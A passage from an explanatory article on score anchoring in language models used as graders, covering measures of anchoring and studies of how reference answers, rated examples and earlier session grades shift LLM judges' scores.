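# Score anchoring in language models used as graders and evaluators

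## How language models grade, and how anchoring of their scores is measured

A language model continues a text by computing which words are likely to come next. Since about 2023, developers have also used these models as graders. Someone puts a piece of work and a marking scheme into the prompt, and the model returns a score. Researchers call a model in this role a judge, and the practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). Judges now mark essays, score other models' answers, review papers and supply the rewards used to train new models.

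Score anchoring is a change in a judge's score caused by another score in the prompt, called the anchor, while the graded work stays the same. The anchor may be a label on a model answer, the mark on an example, or a note of an earlier grader's score. People who rely on a judge usually assume that its score depends only on the work and the marking scheme, and anchoring is one way that assumption can fail.

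### What the judge receives and what it returns

Most judges are ordinary chat models with a long prompt. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025), which studies how details of the prompt shift scores, adapts a typical template. The template first tells the judge to write feedback on the response and then give an integer score from 1 to 5. It then provides, in order, an optional reference answer for comparison under a heading that states its score, a rubric describing each of the five score levels, the question, and the response to grade.

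Some prompts also include rated examples, which are pieces of work shown with the scores they received. Designers sometimes add these specifically to anchor the judge's scores. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a judge whose prompt contained one scored example from the same category as the work, intended as a concrete reference point that would keep the scale steady from one query to the next. A prompt may also include history, such as the judge's earlier verdicts in the same conversation or a record of a previous round of review.

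### The score as a draw from a distribution

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a numeral. At each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. At the position where the score belongs, the probabilities of "1", "2", "3" and so on make up a distribution over scores. *TrustJudge* (2025) writes this as P(S = s | R), the probability of score s given the response R. With everything that the model actually conditions on, the expression is longer:

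P(S = s | task, reference answer, rubric, examples, history, work, feedback written so far)

The model computes the score from the whole prompt, not just the essay being graded, so any number in the prompt can affect the score, even one in the heading of a reference answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given number does, and by how much. If the model writes feedback before scoring, an anchor can also affect the score indirectly by changing the feedback.

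To get a single score from the distribution, most work takes the most likely token (the mode) or samples one at random from the distribution, while some recent work takes the mean, according to *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025). For a yes-or-no verdict, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", and treats the verdict itself as that figure reduced to one bit.

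The choice between the mode and the mean matters a good deal when measuring anchoring. Suppose a judge puts 5% on a score of 2, 50% on 3 and 45% on 4 for one essay. The mode is 3 and the mean is 3.40. An anchor that moves five percentage points from 3 to 4 raises the mode by a full point but raises the mean only to 3.45. For another essay, the judge puts 10% on 3 and 90% on 4. An anchor that moves 35 percentage points from 4 to 3 leaves the mode at 4 but lowers the mean from 3.90 to 3.55. Using only the mode exaggerates the first change and misses the second, which is larger.

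Randomly drawn scores can differ even without an anchor. Two independent draws from the first essay's distribution differ about 55% of the time, so an experimenter who samples scores has to know how often the judge's scores differ between draws before attributing a difference to an anchor. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the draw, to zero. Written reasoning also narrows the gap between the methods. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that distributions are often sharper after the model has reasoned in writing, and the mean then lies close to the mode.

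### The human origin of the idea

The term "anchoring" comes from psychology. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to produce a number between 0 and 100. The subjects first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among subjects who started from 10 and 45 among those who started from 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not shrink the gap. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people adjust from a starting value and stop too soon, and they called the resulting bias towards that value anchoring.

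Human markers show something similar when they can see an earlier mark. Vidal Rodeiro (2007), in *Agreement between outcomes from different double marking models*, had senior examiners re-mark 200 scripts from a British school examination in English, scored out of 40. One examiner marked a clean copy of each script, and another marked a copy with the original marks and comments still on it. On clean scripts, the new mark differed from the original by 5.64 marks on average and matched it exactly in 3% of cases. When examiners could see the original marks, the average difference fell to 1.84 marks and exact matches rose to 36%. Examiners marking clean scripts gave 25.3 on average, about three marks above the original average of 22.1, while those who could see the first marks gave 22.7. They could also see the comments, so the marks alone may not explain the whole effect. Vidal Rodeiro also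 suggests that the second examiner may see why the first gave the mark and reasonably agree.

### Five measures

The baseline score bᵢ is the score a judge gives item i with no anchor in the prompt. The same judge gives the item a score of aᵢ when the prompt includes the anchor. The item's human score is hᵢ, and n is the number of items.

- Mean shift = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)
- Flip rate = (number of items where aᵢ ≠ bᵢ) / n
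- Mean absolute deviation = (1/n) Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|
- Anchor slope = (mean score under the high anchor − mean score under the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)
- Correlation with human scores = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(hᵢ − h̄) / √[Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (hᵢ − h̄)²], where ā and h̄ are averages

The slope derives from an index that Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995. They first collected estimates from a calibration group that saw no anchor, then set the low and high anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates, so that "low" and "high" had a definite meaning for each question. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) defines the index as the difference between the two anchored groups' medians divided by the difference between the anchors, and puts the usual human value at about 0.4 to 0.6. For the wheel-of-fortune experiment, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 −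 10), or 0.36. A slope of 1 means the score moves point for point with the anchor, and a slope of 0 means the anchor's value doesn't affect the average score.

The formula in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* takes the absolute value of the ratio. For judges, it seems better to keep the sign, because it distinguishes a pull towards the anchor number from a contrast effect, which pushes the score away from it. For example, a judge might mark an essay down because a brilliant example appears next to it.

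In a hypothetical case, a judge scores five essays from 0 to 5, first with no anchor, then with a line in the prompt giving an earlier score of 2, and then with that score changed to 5.

| Essay | Human score | No anchor | Anchor of 2 | Anchor of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

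The measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Anchor of 2 | Anchor of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Flip rate | 80% | 40% |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Correlation with human scores (0.90 with no anchor) | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The anchor slope, which uses both columns, is (3.4 − 2.6) / (5 − 2) = 0.27. Using medians instead of means would give (4 − 3) / 3 = 0.33, but the median version can be unstable when the scale is coarse and there are few items.

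The two anchors produced equal and opposite mean shifts, but the anchor of 2 changed twice as many scores. It pulled essay A up and essays B, D and E down, so these changes partly cancelled in the average. When the two conditions are pooled, the mean shift is exactly zero, even though six of the ten anchored scores changed. An experimenter who used anchors on both sides of the baseline and reported only the pooled mean shift would miss the anchoring effect.

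The correlation with human scores rose under the anchor of 5, mostly because that anchor happened to push essay E to the score the human gave it. A higher correlation therefore doesn't prove that a judge ignored the anchor.

A second judge gives baseline scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which match the human scores exactly. Any mention of an earlier score, whether 2 or 5, makes this judge one point harsher, so it returns 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in both cases. The mean shift is −1, a fifth of the scale, the flip rate is 100% and the mean absolute deviation is 1. Yet the anchor slope is (2 − 2) / 3 = 0, because the average score is the same under both anchors. The presence of the line mentioning an earlier score moved the scores, perhaps because it implies that the essay is a resubmission, but the number in it had no influence. The correlation with human scores is 1 before and after, since subtracting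 a constant doesn't change the order or spacing of the scores.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, raise this last problem for comparisons between grading scales and instead use the intraclass correlation, which measures whether two raters give the same numbers. For the second judge, whose only error is the difference between the two raters' averages, it equals the variance between essays (2.5) divided by the sum of that variance and the variance between the averages (0.5). The lost point therefore lowers the intraclass correlation from 1, its value with no anchor, to 0.83.

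### What a clean test needs

The graded work has to be identical in every condition, which was not the case in an early study of human markers. Murphy (1979), in *Removing the marks from examination scripts before remarking them*, found that examiners' agreement with the original marks differed considerably once those marks were removed, but the scripts with marks and the scripts without were two separate sets of a hundred, and one set may have been harder to mark. Fearnley (2005), in *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE*, used the same hundred scripts in both conditions to remove that doubt. This is easy to do with a language model, because each call can start from a fresh prompt that contains nothing from earlier gradings of the same essay.

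The experimenter should also set the anchor at random. In ordinary use, good essays tend to have high earlier scores, so a second score that resembles the first may only reflect the quality of the essay. A random anchor is uninformative about the work, so any systematic movement towards it must come from the number. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) drew the earlier scores in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* at random, though only from below the pass mark.

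If a study uses only low anchors, a fall in scores could come from a pull towards the low number or from general harshness like the second judge's. Adding a high anchor separates the two, since only a pull should raise scores. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) looks for significant differences between answers given after a high hint and after a low hint, and counts them as bias if the high hint produced the higher answers. Of 162 such differences, only 11 went the other way. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) repeated the United Nations question on language models with the original anchors of 10 and 65. A second set of trials raised the pair in steps from 15 and 70 to 35 and 90, keeping the anchors 55 points apart. Varying the pair guards against a result that depends on two particular numbers. These were estimation questions, with no rubric and no work to grade, but the same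 logic applies to judges.

The last requirement is a control prompt that contains an irrelevant number, because an anchored prompt nearly always differs from the baseline by more than a digit. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), the control prompt asked only for an estimate, while the anchored prompt also told the model to compare the quantity with a given value first, so a difference in the answers could come from the value or from the extra step. For the invented essays, a suitable control would replace "Earlier score: 5" with "Form number: 5", in the same place and at the same length, and do the same for 2. The judge is responding mainly to the digit itself if the form number moves scores as much as the earlier score does, and to the digit's meaning as a grade if only the earlier score moves them.

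Rated examples need a different control because each contains a text as well as a score. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* describes versions of the prompt with a good example, a bad one, one of each, and an example from an unrelated category. The last version tests whether the example has to resemble the work being graded to affect the grading. To isolate the effect of the score, an experimenter would have to keep the example's text fixed and change only its score.

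## Reference answers and rated examples in the prompt

Li and colleagues at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, were using a judge to score a financial advisory assistant. When they added one example answer worth 4 points to the judge's prompt, the scores of other, unrelated answers shifted. They give no figures for the shift, but it led them to run a controlled experiment on reference answers with scores attached.

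### Reference answers marked from 1 to 5

The experiment used two collections of model-written responses that human annotators had scored. BiGGen Bench has 2,780 responses to 695 tasks, and FLASK has 2,001 responses to 200 prompts. Five judge models each scored every response from 1 to 5 using a rubric but no reference answer, which gave the baseline scores. They then scored the same responses with a reference answer in the prompt, under a heading that stated the reference's score.

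Both collections include a reference answer with a score of 5 for every task, but none with scores of 1 to 4, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o produce them. One model wrote an answer to fit the rubric's description of a given score, such as 2, and the other checked whether it fit. If it didn't, the process started again.

Adding the full-mark reference changed between 35% and 49% of the scores.

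| Judge | BiGGen Bench: flip rate | BiGGen Bench: mean absolute deviation | FLASK: flip rate | FLASK: mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.5% | 0.56 | 45.6% | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.0% | 0.49 | 45.1% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.6% | 0.77 | 44.6% | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36.5% | 0.44 | 40.5% | 0.57 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 35.4% | 0.41 | 48.6% | 0.62 |

Among the GPT-4o scores on FLASK that changed, the average change was about 1.6 points (the mean absolute deviation divided by the flip rate), so many responses moved by two points or more on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues also tried printing the rubric in descending order, which changed only 23% of GPT-4o's FLASK scores, by about 1.2 points on average. The reference had the larger effect in nearly every such comparison. The exception was Qwen3-8B on BiGGen Bench, where reversing the rubric changed 46% of scores.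 GPT-4o was generally the steadiest judge under the other changes, but it had the highest flip rate on BiGGen Bench when the prompt included the reference.

These shifts seem to have improved the scores. Li and colleagues found that agreement with the human annotators was at or near its best with the full-mark reference. Without a reference, the rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the human scores, which compares only the order of the responses, was 0.57 on BiGGen Bench and 0.55 on FLASK. With a full-mark reference and a majority vote over three gradings, it was 0.60 and 0.63. The vote may account for some of the gain.

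When the reference answer was marked 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the two Qwen models tended to give scores close to the reference's own, regardless of the response. Li and colleagues therefore recommend that any reference answer be one that deserves full marks.

### Separating the number from the text

The experiment does not isolate the effect of the number above the reference. The baseline prompt contained no reference, so a changed score under the full-mark reference could come from the "5" in the heading, from having a good answer to compare with, or from the altered task description, in which the judge was told to expect a reference. Comparing a reference marked 5 with one marked 2 does not isolate the number either, because the text and its source also changed. The full-mark references came with the datasets, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote the others.

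A reference answer can change marks substantially even with no score attached. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1) mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from British school examinations and university textbooks. The models marked each answer with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a false solution made by a mechanical change such as flipping a sign or multiplying the result by ten.

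Yeadon and colleagues measured error as the average distance from the human mark, as a share of the marks available. The error of the five judges' average mark was 0.127 with no solution, 0.083 with the correct one and 0.316 with the false one. On the 652 answers that human markers had given full marks, the individual judges' errors with the false solution ranged from about 0.29 to 0.60. The false solution had less effect on the order of the answers, with the rank correlation falling from 0.885 with the correct solution to 0.772 with the false one. The judges had been told to compare each answer with the solution and to be strict, so they were partly following instructions. But the instructions were the same for correct and false solutions, and neither kind stated a score, so the difference in error came from the text of the solutions.

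The same cause could explain most of the changed scores that Li and colleagues report. Their results for references with low marks are harder to explain by the text alone. An ordinary response should look better next to a poor answer, yet three judges gave scores near the poor answer's mark. This suggests that the number influenced the judges, or that they treated anything called a reference answer as a target and gave responses resembling it the same mark. But if scores simply moved towards the printed number, they should also cluster around 5 when the reference has full marks, and Li and colleagues saw no comparable clustering.

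An experiment could settle this with six prompts. For each task, the experimenter would choose one reference text that human markers agree is worth 3 and keep its wording fixed throughout. One prompt would leave the reference out. The others would include it under the headings "Reference answer", "Reference answer (score 2)", "Reference answer (score 4)", "Reference answer (item 2)" and "Reference answer (item 4)". Kapetanovic and colleagues use a similar design for earlier scores: one of their prompts has no history, another presents the work as a revision, and a third also gives a score. Applied to references, their decomposition is

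mean(scored reference) − mean(no reference) = [mean(unscored reference) − mean(no reference)] + [mean(scored reference) − mean(unscored reference)]

The first bracket is the effect of the text, and the second is the effect of attaching a score. Li and colleagues measured only their total. In the six-prompt version, comparing "score 4" with "score 2" gives the anchor slope, and the item numbers control for the effect of an irrelevant digit.

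A positive slope could still have two explanations. If a middling answer carries a score of 4, the judge might reasonably infer that the marking is lenient and raise every score. (A later section discusses how a supplied score can be good evidence.) Or the judge's scores might simply move towards 4. The average rises in both cases, but individual responses get different scores in each, as in this invented example.

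| | Response A | Response B | Response C | Response D | Response E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Judge infers lenient marking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Scores move halfway to 4 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Only the pull towards 4 lowers the score of the best response, so an experimenter would need to report changes at each baseline score as well as the slope.

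### The mix and order of rated examples

A rated example, unlike a reference answer, usually responds to another task or comes from another student. A prompt can contain several rated examples, and their order and the balance of their scores may affect the judge. Research on sentiment classification had already found both effects in language models. The models tended to return the label that most of the examples had (majority-label bias) and the label of the last example (recency bias).

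Yoshida (2024), in *The Impact of Example Selection in Few-shot Prompting on Automated Essay Scoring*, looked for both in essay marking. The study is now mainly of historical interest because it covers three versions of GPT-3.5 and three of GPT-4 from 2023 and January 2024. Each version scored 72 essays by learners of English, which experts had rated high, medium or low in equal numbers. Yoshida used 118 prompts. One had no examples. The other 117 had one, two or three, and covered every ordered combination of high, medium and low, with three different sets of essays for each combination. The prompts gave high examples a score of 4, medium ones 3 and low ones 2.

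To separate the two biases, Yoshida ran a regression on the prompts with three examples. Some predictors counted the high, medium and low examples, and others recorded which kind came last. Yoshida divided the scores by 5 and rescaled each predictor to a standard deviation of 1, so the published coefficients need converting before they mean anything in points. A predictor that equals 1 in a third of prompts and 0 in the rest has a standard deviation of √(1/3 × 2/3), or 0.471. For the January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, the coefficients were 0.0150 when a high example came last and −0.0207 when a low one did. With the number of each kind held constant, changing the last example from high to low therefore changes the score by

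(−0.0207 − 0.0150) / 0.471 × 5 = −0.38 points

For the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the same calculation gives (−0.0035 − 0.0020) / 0.471 × 5, or −0.06. Since the two examples' scores are two points apart, the anchor slope is half the change with its sign reversed.

| Judge | Change in score when the last example goes from high to low | Anchor slope |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | −0.27 | 0.14 |
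| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | −0.33 | 0.16 |
| GPT-3.5, January 2024 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4, January 2024 | +0.03 | −0.01 |

The balance of high and low ratings among the examples mattered much less. With the last example's rating held constant, replacing one high-rated example with a low-rated one raised the January 2024 GPT-3.5's scores by about 0.06 points, a small contrast effect and the opposite of majority-label bias. No such replacement changed the scores of any of the six versions by as much as 0.07 points.

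These slopes have the same weakness as the results for reference answers, because an example with a lower rating is also a weaker essay. The regression explained only 20% to 24% of the variation in an essay's GPT-3.5 scores across prompts. Something other than the examples' ratings caused the rest, and an obvious candidate is the particular essays that Yoshida drew as examples.

The bias sometimes improved agreement with the experts, which Yoshida measured by quadratic weighted kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 tended to overrate essays when it had no examples, and putting a low-rated example last improved agreement. The November 2023 version tended to underrate them, and putting a low-rated example last reduced agreement. Yoshida suggests that the example offset the model's tendency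 in the first case and added to it in the second, but says that this does not explain all the results.

A later model also showed a recency effect. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models*, Kubesch, Huber and Havas (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to grade German examination texts. In one set-up, the model guessed the grade of each example and then saw the correct one before grading a new text. It graded too harshly when the examples ran from best to worst, and too generously when the order was reversed. Kubesch and colleagues don't report the size of the shift.

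Majority-label effects can be much larger when the judge gives a verdict instead of a score. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) studied a judge that accepts or rejects answers to questions about videos by comparing them with the correct answers. The judge was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, and its prompt contained four examples with verdicts. Ahmad and colleagues varied how many of the examples were accepted, while the judged answers, 200 from each of two datasets (NExT-QA and MSVD-QA), stayed identical to the byte. Two people had labelled the same answers, and another language model settled their disagreements.

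| Accepted examples out of four | NExT-QA: answers accepted | MSVD-QA: answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| Two (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| Three | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three accepted examples in the prompt, the judge accepted 29.5 percentage points more answers than the human consensus on NExT-QA and 19.5 points more on MSVD-QA. The consensus rejected 87 of the 200 NExT-QA answers, and the judge accepted 66 of those, a false-positive rate of 76%. With one accepted example out of four, it wrongly accepted 33, or 38%.

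Ahmad and colleagues conclude that unbalanced examples can inflate acceptance but did not deflate it over the range they tested. They attribute this to the judge's existing bias towards "Yes", which accepting examples reinforce and rejecting examples must first overcome. They could have tested this explanation by recording the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", but did not. The verdict is whichever word is more probable, so rejecting examples could have lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.9 to 0.6 for many answers without changing any verdicts.

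The evidence for the inflation also comes from only one set of four examples, used on both datasets. That set had a different mix of question types from the others, so the mix of verdicts is not the only possible cause. Tests with a single example offer some support for an effect of verdicts, since acceptance rates were 5.1 points higher on NExT-QA and 7.4 points higher on MSVD-QA with an accepted example than with a rejected one. But one rejected example gave a slightly higher rate on NExT-QA than one accepted example, and in these larger runs the examples may also have influenced the model that wrote the answers. Acceptance on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% across five draws of a single example, so a result from only one example may largely depend on which example was drawn.

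There is less evidence on how the order of examples affects recent frontier models. The experiments below on GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 vary whether the prompt contains examples, or which ones, but do not test their order separately. It is therefore unclear whether these models, like the later GPT-4 versions, show almost no recency bias.

### Using rated examples to set the scale

Many designers want the examples to move the scores. A rubric might define a 4 as "good with minor flaws", but an example is needed to show how minor the flaws have to be. The judge in *Taming Variability* (2025) scores short answers from 0 to 100, and its prompt includes a low, a middle and a high example to reduce score compression, the tendency to use only a narrow part of the scale. Examples may also introduce their own standard. In *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), which describes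 grading in a bioinformatics course, models given graded examples without a rubric were too generous. Using the rubric and examples together gave marks between those from either alone.

Yeadon and colleagues give the clearest measurements of such an effect on newer models. Besides the physics questions, they had the same five judges mark short essays on subjects such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. Five human markers had already scored 60 scripts of five essays each out of 100. They put five of these scripts, at the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the human marks, into the prompt with their scores. The judges then marked the other 55.

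| | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average error of the judges' combined mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | – |
| Judges with no marking guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 |
| Judges with a marking scheme | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 |
| Judges with a scheme and rated scripts | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 |

The marking scheme barely changed the average mark, while the rated scripts raised it by more than 10 points, close to the human average. The error, measured as the distance from the average of the five human marks, fell by about three quarters. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, it fell from 25.1 with no guidance to 3.4.

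The judges' ordering of the scripts came no closer to the human ordering. The rank correlation between the judges' combined marks and the human average was 0.09 with no guidance, −0.04 with the scheme and 0.03 with the rated scripts, all indistinguishable from zero. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that the judges were inferring where marks usually fall instead of telling good essays from bad. They also point out that the human markers hardly agreed with each other; their average rank correlation was 0.05. With a human ordering that unreliable, even an excellent judge's correlation would probably be close to zero, so the experiment can't show whether the rated scripts improved the judges' ordering or made it worse.

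The fall in error is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that gave every script 66 would probably have had a smaller error. Yeadon and colleagues put the human markers' reliability, the share of the variation in single marks that reflects real differences between scripts, at 0.035. The average of five marks would then have a standard deviation of about 6.1 × √(0.035 + 0.965/5), or 2.9. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, giving every script 66 would produce an average error of about 0.8 × 2.9, or 2.3 points, compared with 3.2 points for the five judges with the rated scripts.

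RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judges, provides a test that depends only on the order of the scores. Each question has four responses, one of them correct, and the judge passes if it scores the correct one highest. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, used about 1,750 of these questions to test the scored example described in the previous section, which they call calibration context. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored each response from 1 to 10 without extended reasoning, and a tie for first place counted as a failure. The percentages show how often the judge passed when it graded each response once and when its score was the average of eight gradings.

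| Example in the prompt | One grading | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A correct response (high) | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| An incorrect response (low) | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| From another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one grading, every version with an example did slightly better than the baseline without one, but only the low-rated example's gain was as large as the baseline's 95% margin of error, about two points. An example from another category helped as much as a high-rated one from the same category, which Lail and Markham take as a sign that examples help the model use the scale more consistently rather than show it what a good answer in that category looks like. Averaging eight gradings raised accuracy by almost ten points, and adding an example to that made no clear difference.

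These results are weak evidence about anchoring, because the benchmark only compares responses to the same question. If an example lowered the scores of all four responses by two points, the same response would still win. The stated purpose of the example was to keep the scale steady from one question to the next, which the benchmark does not test. The example's score also came from the judge, so the example could not correct a judge that was too harsh or too lenient to begin with. The small gain from the low example could come from breaking ties. With no example and one grading, 20.4% of questions ended in a tie, which counts as a failure, and an example that spread the scores out would turn some of those ties into passes. Lail and Markham suggest instead that a judge may be better at distinguishing a response from a known bad one than at matching it to a good one.

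### Choosing examples that resemble the work

One way to reduce the risk that a badly chosen example misleads a judge is to choose new examples for each piece of work. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (2025) describes a grader that does this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. For each student answer, the grader retrieves the graded answers with the nearest embeddings as examples.

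Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *DA-RAC*, developed the idea further in work for the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their judge sees an instruction and two responses and says which response is better. The method first measures the distance d between the new instruction x and each instruction xᵢ in a pool of comparisons that people have already labelled:

dᵢ = α × [1 − cos(φ(x), φ(xᵢ))] + (1 − α) × GED(Gₓ, Gᵢ)

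Here φ is the embedding, and the cosine is near 1 when two embeddings point the same way. G is a graph of the causes, contrasts and conditions in a text, and GED, the graph edit distance, is the cost of the changes needed to turn one graph into the other. The number α sets the balance between meaning and logical form. The method then takes the five nearest comparisons and gives each a weight:

wᵢ = exp(−λdᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−λdⱼ)

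With λ at 1, an example at distance 0.2 gets about 1.5 times the weight of one at distance 0.6. In the default version, the weights only determine the order of the examples in the prompt, so that order is part of the treatment, which matters if judges have a recency bias.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on 50 comparisons, running each three times.

| Examples in the prompt | GPT-4o mini: accuracy | GPT-5.1: accuracy |
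|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Nearest | 91.3% | 84.7% |
| Random | 52.0% | 76.0% |
| Closest to the pool's average | 66.7% | 68.7% |
| Chosen to differ from one another | 64.7% | 80.7% |

Random examples lowered GPT-4o mini's performance by 18 points, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that irrelevant examples mislead a judge. GPT-5.1 did slightly better with random examples than with none, but examples close to the pool's average lowered its performance by four points, or two comparisons out of 50. It also did four points better with the nearest examples than with deliberately varied ones, a difference too small to rule out chance.

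A more serious problem with the 91.3% is that the human label in this dataset is always 0, meaning the same response position is correct every time. Each example in the prompt shows the human-preferred answer, so a judge that ignored the responses and copied the examples' label would score 100%. Majority-label bias would also push the judge towards the right answer, since all five examples have the same label. Wu and colleagues disclose that always answering 0 would give a perfect score, but they leave that strategy out of their comparison. If the random examples carried the same label, copying can't fully explain the result, because GPT-4o mini did badly with those examples. But a judge may copy more readily from an example that resembles the case it is judging. Swapping the two responses in half of the comparisons, in both the examples and the test items, would separate copying from better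 judgment.

The Austrian examination texts offer a comparison without this flaw, though on a weaker judge. Kubesch and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa to measure the agreement between Llama 3.3 70B's final grades and the human ones. It was 0.29 with no examples and 0.48 with the single most similar graded text in the prompt. A fixed set of the best, an average and the worst text gave 0.46, a difference too small to be meaningful with about a hundred texts to grade. The seven most similar texts gave only 0.38. Similarity may help, but here a fixed set covering the whole range worked about as well, and it allows every student's work to be graded with the same examples.

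### Setting the scale outside the prompt

Designers can also correct the scale without showing the judge any scores. People mark a sample of essays, the judge scores the same essays with no examples in its prompt, and the designer works out a conversion from the judge's scores to the human ones. The simplest conversion is a straight line, corrected score = a + b × judge's score, where a adjusts for harshness and b for compression. According to *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which examines how models score essays from public collections, 30 to 100 human-marked essays are enough to remove most of the error that this method can remove. Some correction is needed because, in the same study, two models that correlated equally well with human scores differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated gradings does not fix this, because a harsh judge's average score is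 still too low.

The conversion happens after the judge has finished, so the human marks can't act as anchors. If b is positive, the conversion also preserves the judge's ranking of the essays, so it can't correct a bad ranking. It has to be redone when the model changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* reports that upgrading to a newer version of the same model shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale, and that rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five shifts.

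## Work graded earlier in the same session

A long grading session adds rated examples to those the designer chose. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so when a teacher grades thirty essays in one chat, the software resends the whole conversation with each new essay. The prompt for the thirtieth essay contains the first 29, their grades and any comments the model wrote about them. Some developers put all the essays into one prompt and ask for a list of grades. The model then writes each grade after the earlier ones in the same reply, so the earlier grades can affect it too. Both arrangements avoid repeating the marking instructions for every essay.

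### Assimilation and contrast

Earlier grades can influence the next one in two directions. Assimilation moves it towards them, and contrast moves it away.

To find out which is happening, an experimenter can collect baseline scores and then have the judge grade the same items in a session. The regression is

sₜ = α + βsₜ₋₁ + γbₜ + u + εₜ

where sₜ is the score of the item in position t, sₜ₋₁ is the score just before it, bₜ is the current item's baseline score, u is the overall leniency of the session and εₜ is random error. The coefficient β works like the anchor slope. If β is 0.2, raising the previous score from 1 to 5 raises the current score by 0.8 points, which is assimilation. If β is −0.2, it lowers the current score by 0.8 points, which is contrast.

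Without the baseline score, the regression could show assimilation where there is none. If the essays happen to be ordered from best to worst, neighbouring essays get similar scores because they are similar in quality. Leaving out u causes the same problem, since all the scores in a harsh session are low.

A nonzero β doesn't show whether the judge is responding to the previous score or to the previous work, because good work usually gets a high score. As with rated examples, an experimenter can separate the two effects by changing only the previous score.

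### Fifty reading reports graded three ways

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading*, used real coursework to test how a session's history affects LLM grading. They collected 180 reports in which graduate students on a software engineering course in Hong Kong discussed a research paper. Each report had been graded by one of five teaching assistants.

To test whether session history affects scores, Zhou and colleagues had Grok-4.1-Fast grade the first 50 reports in three ways: independently, in one session in ascending alphabetical order by file name, and in another session in descending order. In both sessions, the prompt for each report included all the previous exchanges. They ran each condition three times and averaged the scores.

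They compared the conditions using an intraclass correlation and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether scores tend to be higher in one condition than in another. Their version of the intraclass correlation, unlike the one described in the first section, ignores any constant difference between two sets of scores.

| Conditions compared | Wilcoxon p-value | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|
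| Ascending and independent | < 0.001 | 0.374 |
| Descending and independent | < 0.001 | 0.511 |
| Ascending and descending | 0.151 | 0.532 |

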